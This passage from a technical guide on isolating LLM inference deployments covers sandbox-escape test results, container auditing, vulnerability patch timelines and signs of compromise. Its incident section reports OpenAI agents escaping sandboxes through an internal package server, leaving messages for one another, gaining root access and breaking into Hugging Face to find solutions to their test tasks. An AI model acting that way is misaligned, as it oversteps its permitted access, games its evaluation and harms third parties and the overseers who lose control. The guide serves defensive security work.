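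These results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, so if it made all five attempts at each task, it succeeded in 76 of 90, or 84%. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so some of the improvement may come from longer runs.

The sandbox had crashed in all 14 failures. Crashes also accounted for between 47% and 65% of the failures of three other new models. They typically happened early, about a tenth of the way through an attempt. A crashed sandbox is therefore a useful warning sign, and the harness should alert someone instead of silently restarting the task.

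Every container in the test had a security hole, so these figures measure how likely a capable model is to exploit an operator's mistake, not how often it would escape from a well-configured, fully patched container. Nobody monitored the models during the test, which also excluded escapes from virtual machines.

Such mistakes are easy to make, even for specialists. While developing the test, the researchers found that models had escaped in four unplanned ways, two of which used default login credentials left in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should consider plain Docker insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

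### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A strong sandbox can still fail if the code inside it is allowed to use a vulnerable service. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, in the incident from the previous section. OpenAI published its own account in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. The models' code ran in containers with no direct internet access. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the containers could reach Artifactory, an internal server that downloaded software packages from the internet for them. Many containers shared the same Artifactory login. Some research workloads could also use a web cache.

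| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | an agent leaves a message for other agents on Artifactory |
| May 26 | agents use Artifactory to reach the internet |
| June 26 | agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory |
| July 4–7 | Artifactory fails under the load; OpenAI finds the intrusion, rebuilds the server and resumes the tests |
| July 8 | agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server |
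| July 11–13 | agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | an alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role |

On July 9, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which those controls allowed it to use.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, so an impossible task gave them more time to look for a way out.

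The agents also gained root access to a machine in OpenAI's own research cluster through a Linux flaw that already had a public exploit, and later gained administrator access to a cluster. They replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement.

If a weight host had fetched its engine from the same server as that image, and by name instead of by hash, the attacker's code could have started next to the weights. The engine's images and packages should come from a server that no sandbox can reach.

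OpenAI had several earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different attack.

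After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one for the wider cluster. Workloads can't change their own network limits, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they are still allowed to use. It is also isolating software that an attacker could compromise "while processing model outputs". OpenAI gives no examples, but a serving engine's output parser fits that description.

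### Each permitted service is part of the boundary

If a firewall rule lets a sandbox use a package server, hostile code in the sandbox may be able to make that server do more than deliver packages. One such server, Artifactory, could fetch data from the internet and store files that other agents could read, and it held its own credentials. Each permitted service therefore needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox. In the reference layout, the sandbox is allowed to contact Python's public package sites directly, so hostile code could try to send data out through them.

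| Permitted service | What it may give the code | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| package server | a route to the internet; a place to leave messages | packages already installed in the sandbox's image |
| web cache | a way to send data out in the addresses it requests | the harness fetches approved pages |
| shared storage | contact with other tasks; files planted for later users | a new, empty folder for each task |
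| proxy to the engine | the engine's whole API | one permitted path, with limits on each request |

In the example installation, the operator can install the usual Python packages when building the sandbox's image, then turn the network off. After that, though, the agent can't install a missing package by itself.

If agents have to install packages, the operator can run a server that holds copies of approved packages and has no internet connection. The operator adds new packages from another machine, by hand or on a schedule, and the sandbox has read-only access to them. An attacker who takes over the server gains no route to the internet but could still tamper with packages that other sandboxes will install. Signing the packages reduces that risk if each sandbox checks the signatures itself.

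## Auditing a deployment: a worked example

To judge how well an operator has isolated the example installation, an auditor can assume that an attacker takes over one part at a time. For each part, the auditor asks what the attacker could then read, change and reach.

The table compares two versions of the installation. In the default version, the operator chose the quickest option at each step. vLLM runs as root in an ordinary Docker container, the gateway and harness run on the same machine, and vLLM's demo tools execute the Python code the model writes. The hardened version follows the advice in the previous sections. vLLM runs in tokens-only mode behind a proxy, in a container inside a virtual machine that has no network card. The gateway, harness, text server and code sandbox run on other machines.

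| Part | Question | Default installation | Hardened installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | read | conversations and login data | the same |
| | change | requests and replies | the same |
| | reach | harness, all the engine's open ports | harness |
| Harness | read | conversations, credentials for tools | the same |
| | change | prompts, replies and tool calls; the weights, through `/update_weights` | prompts, replies and tool calls |
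| | reach | all the engine's open ports, the internet | text server, sandbox service, one path on the engine's proxy |
| Text processing | read | conversations, weight files | conversations |
| | change | replies; the cache of compiled GPU kernels | replies and tool calls |
| | reach | GPU workers, the internet, Docker and through it the host | nothing; it only answers the harness |
| GPU worker | read | weights, KV cache, credentials in its environment | weights, KV cache |
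| | change | weights, replies, the cache of compiled GPU kernels | weights and cache until the next restart; the tokens it returns |
| | reach | the host's GPU driver, internal services, the internet | its virtual machine's GPU driver, the proxy |
| GPU driver | read | the host's memory | the virtual machine's memory |
| | change | the host, including its logs | the virtual machine |
| | reach | everything the host can reach | the hypervisor, the proxy |
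| Code sandbox | read | the task's files, possibly cloud credentials | the task's files |
| | change | its output; the weights, through `/update_weights` | its output |
| | reach | the engine's ports, cloud metadata service, the internet | nothing |

Hardening mostly changes what an attacker can reach, but an attacker in the GPU worker can read the weights in both versions. Preventing that would require a different design, such as GIFT's separate monitor.

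The hardened version also adds a proxy, which needs its own audit. An attacker who takes over the proxy can see every token and call all of the engine's endpoints, including those the proxy normally blocks. The small program that connects vsock to the engine's Unix socket can also enforce the proxy's list of paths inside the virtual machine.

### Reading a setting and testing a property

An auditor's failed attempt to open a connection from inside the running container is better evidence of network isolation than `--network=none` in the engine's start command. The operator may have started the container with a different command, or the software may not enforce the setting.

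According to vuln.today's *Vllm*, several recent vLLM flaws broke such guarantees. From version 0.22.1 to 0.28.0, vLLM ignored the operator's pinned model revision when loading some files for two model types (CVE-2026-100653). An auditor could detect this by comparing the hashes of the loaded files with those of the approved revision. Another flaw let a single malformed request block all later ones while `/health` still reported the server as healthy (CVE-2026-114051). A monitoring system should therefore also request a short reply from the model.

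A flaw in GPUStack, a program for managing GPU clusters, shows why the auditor should also test from outside. Before version 2.2.0, GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many operators put a web proxy on the same machine, so every visitor's request seemed to come from that machine, and anyone on the internet could become administrator. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) notes that filtering out forged headers did not help, because an attacker could send a normal request.

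| Claim | Setting to read | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy permits only one path | the proxy's list of paths | request `/version` and `/tokenize` from the harness's machine |
| The engine has no other open ports | the container's network options | scan every port from another machine and from the code sandbox |
| The engine has no capabilities | `--cap-drop=all` | check that `CapEff` in `/proc/<process>/status` is zero for each engine process |
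| The engine can't change its model files | `:ro` in the volume option | list the mounted folders, then try to create a file in `/model` from the engine's account |
| The engine can't connect to the internet | `--network=none` | try to contact a server that the auditor controls, by name and by address |
| The text server has no weights | the folder in its start command | search all its disks and network drives for weight files |
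| Only approved software gets the model key | the key server's policy | change one file in the image and ask for the key |
| The egress limit works | the rate in the network device | send a file of random data and time it |
| Each task gets a new sandbox | the sandbox service's settings | leave a file behind and look for it in the next task |

The tests should use harmless requests. `/pause` would prove that a control endpoint is open, but it would also stop the service.

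Each test that should end in a refusal needs a matching test that should succeed, because a key server that is switched off also releases no keys. The auditor should therefore request the key three times. The request with the approved image should succeed, and the requests with an altered image and with last month's image, which has known flaws, should be refused. The auditor should also contact the test server from an ordinary machine to confirm that the server is running.

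The auditor can calculate how long the egress test should take. At the limit of 10 megabits per second, a 1 GB file should take a little over 13 minutes. If it arrives in eight seconds, the connection is running at 1 gigabit per second and the limit isn't working.

The audit report should give the date, software versions, command and output of every test, and mark any claim that the auditor checked only by reading a setting. Most of these tests are easy to automate, so the operator can repeat them after each update.

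Tests can't find every weakness. In CVE-2026-115912, attackers could make vLLM unpickle malicious data even with `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION` turned off. An auditor would be unlikely to have found this without reading the source code. The flaw affected only engines that used an optional shared-memory cache in a split deployment, so turning off unused features protected better than testing the setting.

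### Layers that fail together

The example node has several layers of protection, and it is tempting to multiply their chances of failure. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an intruder in the GPU worker has to get past three layers to take over the host: an account with few rights, the removal of all capabilities, and the system-call filter. If each fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together in

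0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125% of cases. That is one in 8,000.

But the operating-system kernel enforces all three layers, and the GPU driver runs inside it. An intruder who exploits the driver can bypass them all at once. If there is a 2% chance of a usable driver flaw, the total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2%, which is one in 50. Improving the three layers barely helps. Even if each failed only 1% of the time, the total would stay just above 2%.

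A virtual machine helps much more because the driver flaw no longer leads directly to the host. If the virtual machine also fails 5% of the time, independently of the driver, the chance of losing the host falls to

0.0201 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but the calculation suggests the auditor may find it useful to note which software enforces each layer. Layers that depend on the same software count as one layer against a flaw in that software.

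The percentages also change over time. A driver flaw may be unlikely to cause harm while nobody knows about it, but once its details are public, any intruder can use it on an unpatched machine. The strength of the boundary therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator installs updates.

### Twelve and a half hours

LMDeploy's image loader was open to server-side request forgery (CVE-2026-33626) because it fetched any web address a client supplied. GitHub published the advisory on its main page on April 21, 2026, at 15:04 UTC. The first attack that the security company Sysdig saw came 12 hours and 31 minutes later.

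Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) is a first-hand account of an attack on a *honeypot*, a deliberately vulnerable server that Sysdig ran to observe attacks. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. Some used the image loader to try to reach the cloud metadata service and to look for databases on the same machine. Others tested whether the server could reach the internet, or tried an endpoint that disconnects engines from one another. The attacker stole nothing of value, but on a real server the first request might have returned cloud credentials.

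At the time, no exploit code was public. Sysdig thinks the advisory gave enough detail to build an attack, since it named the file, the parameter and the missing check. NIST, which runs the NVD, tags the advisory as containing an exploit.

The project had posted the same advisory in its own repository three days earlier. The attacker took about three and a half days from that first posting. Operators who follow the repositories of the software they use would have had three more days to install the fix, version 0.12.3.

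| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| LMDeploy: advisory on GitHub's main page to first observed attack | 12.5 hours |
| LMDeploy: advisory in the project's repository to first observed attack | 3.5 days |
| LMCache: disclosure of CVE-2026-105192 to the advisory listing a fix | 9 days |
| All software: median time to patch a flaw fully | 43 days |
| Exploited flaws: median time from publication to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | 80 days |
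| GPUStack: advisory to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 101 days |

The 43-day median comes from a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that the median was 32 days a year earlier. The organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws was the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19 years, ahead of stolen passwords.

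Attackers don't exploit most flaws as quickly as they did LMDeploy's. For flaws that attackers eventually used, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a median of 80 days from publication to first attack. But attackers had used 23% of those flaws by the day of publication, so even a very fast update would have come too late. Sysdig warns that language models can turn a detailed advisory into an exploit, but VulnCheck found that the number of early attacks has not grown as fast as the number of published flaws.

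### Realistic update times

The Verizon figures cover all kinds of software, and an engine may be easier to update than most, since the operator can build a new container image, test it with real requests, and restart. If the key server checks attestation, the operator also has to update its policy. A day or two is a reasonable target for an urgent fix to the engine. For the GPU driver, whose updates interrupt a single-node service, a week is more realistic, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

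A 43-day cycle would be much too slow for vLLM. Version 0.30.0 came out on September 22, 2026, and by October 26 vuln.today listed fixes in 0.32.0 and had counted 113 vLLM flaws.

Routine updates often install a fix before the flaw becomes public. On October 25, vuln.today published ten vLLM flaws. An operator already running 0.31.0 had the fixes for nine of them, and the tenth affected only engines connected to a separate KV cache system.

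One update doesn't make an engine safe for long, however. An operator who installed LMDeploy 0.12.3 in April still had the pickle flaw CVE-2026-76850, which remained until 0.16.0, according to VulnCheck. The auditor should ask for the release and installation dates of the last several engine and driver updates, because the delay between release and installation is better evidence of how quickly the operator patches than a written policy.

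### When no fix exists

No fixed version of LMCache was available when CVE-2026-105192 became public. JFrog advised operators to keep the cache server's port on the local machine or a trusted network. But as The Hacker News points out, a firewall only reduces the number of possible attackers, because any machine that can still connect can run code on the server.

An operator in this position can work through these options, starting with the one that removes the most risk for the least disruption:

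1. Turn off the vulnerable feature. LMCache can run inside a single vLLM process, for example, and then it doesn't open the port.
2. Block the input that triggers the flaw. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggested a proxy that removes or rewrites image addresses, or disabling image models altogether.
3. Remove what an attacker would gain. Cloud machines on Amazon's service can require a session token for the metadata service, which LMDeploy's image loader could not obtain.
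4. Stop the engine and take the weights off the machine until a fix arrives.

The last option is expensive, and twelve and a half hours is too short to find a manager who can approve it. The operator should therefore decide in advance who may order it, including at night and on weekends.

Installing the fix later doesn't remove an intruder. In at least one attack on GPUStack, the attackers registered their own engine software, which gave them remote access. Suriq recommends treating any exposed server that went unpatched as possibly compromised. JFrog's advisory for LMCache gave operators no way to tell whether they had already been attacked. The safest course is to rebuild the machine from signed files and replace every credential it held, including the model key if the engine could have read it.

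### Signs of compromise on an engine host

An engine repeats the same few tasks, so an intruder's activity can stand out. Security Arsenal recommends watching LMDeploy for connections to unusual destinations, unexpected new programs, and calls to control endpoints. Sysdig's tools raise an alarm when a container contacts the cloud metadata service, regardless of what the engine's logs contain.

Sysdig also writes that an engine should never connect to local or private addresses in normal operation. That is too strict for vLLM, whose processes may use such addresses to communicate with one another, so the operator first has to record which connections a healthy engine makes.

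| Sign | Where to look | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| an attempt to connect to the internet or the metadata service | system-call monitor, firewall | none in the hardened installation |
| a shell or download program starts | system-call monitor | compilers may start while the engine prepares its GPU kernels |
| a request for a control endpoint | the proxy's log | a misconfigured monitoring program |
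| more outgoing data than the generated tokens need | meter outside the virtual machine | log probabilities, if the proxy allows them |
| repeated engine crashes | logs outside the virtual machine | ordinary bugs |
| a busy GPU when there are no requests | GPU usage counters | start-up, an unfinished task |
| changed checksums of the weights or cached GPU kernels | a checking program | a planned update, a memory error |

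Repeated crashes deserve attention because attempts to exploit a memory error often crash the program before one succeeds. A GPU that is busy when the server has no requests may be mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded cryptomining and the theft of credentials from LiteLLM gateways and tool servers.

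Hardening makes detection easier because the engine no longer needs to make outgoing connections, so even one attempt should trigger an alert. In the default installation, such a connection could be a fetch of a user's image, a software download or a theft.

The virtual machine complicates monitoring, though. A monitor on the host can't see individual programs inside it, so the operator needs a second monitor inside. An intruder who becomes root there can switch that monitor off, so it should send its records out immediately, over a channel that counts toward the egress limit. The operator should also treat it as a warning if the records stop. The auditor can test the whole process, from detection to response, by starting a harmless shell in the engine's container and timing how long someone takes to respond.

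### Why activity inside the GPU is hard to see

Most monitoring tools for Linux watch system calls. An engine needs these calls to set up the GPU, but afterward it can normally launch GPU kernels by writing commands into memory that it shares with the GPU. A system-call monitor doesn't detect these launches. Even if it did, it might record only one command for hundreds of GPU kernels, because a single command can replay a recorded sequence of them.

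The GPU's counters show how busy the GPU is, how much memory is in use and how much power it draws, but not which GPU kernel read which address. A GPU kernel stealing the weights could read one GPU's share in a fraction of a second. Ordinary text generation already reads most of the weights for every new token, so one more pass would hardly change the counters.

Profiling tools can record each GPU kernel by name, but they slow the engine down, and a malicious GPU kernel can have a harmless name. They also usually depend on software in the engine's process, where an intruder can interfere with them. GIFT's monitor could keep a reliable record because it launches every GPU kernel itself from outside the engine.

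Without such a monitor, the operator has a better chance of noticing stolen weights once they leave the GPU. Little data normally moves from the GPU to main memory while the engine generates text, unless the engine stores part of its KV cache there. A sudden transfer of many gigabytes is therefore suspicious, but an intruder can spread it over days. The meter on the virtual machine's outbound connection is harder to avoid, because the weights have to cross that connection in some form.
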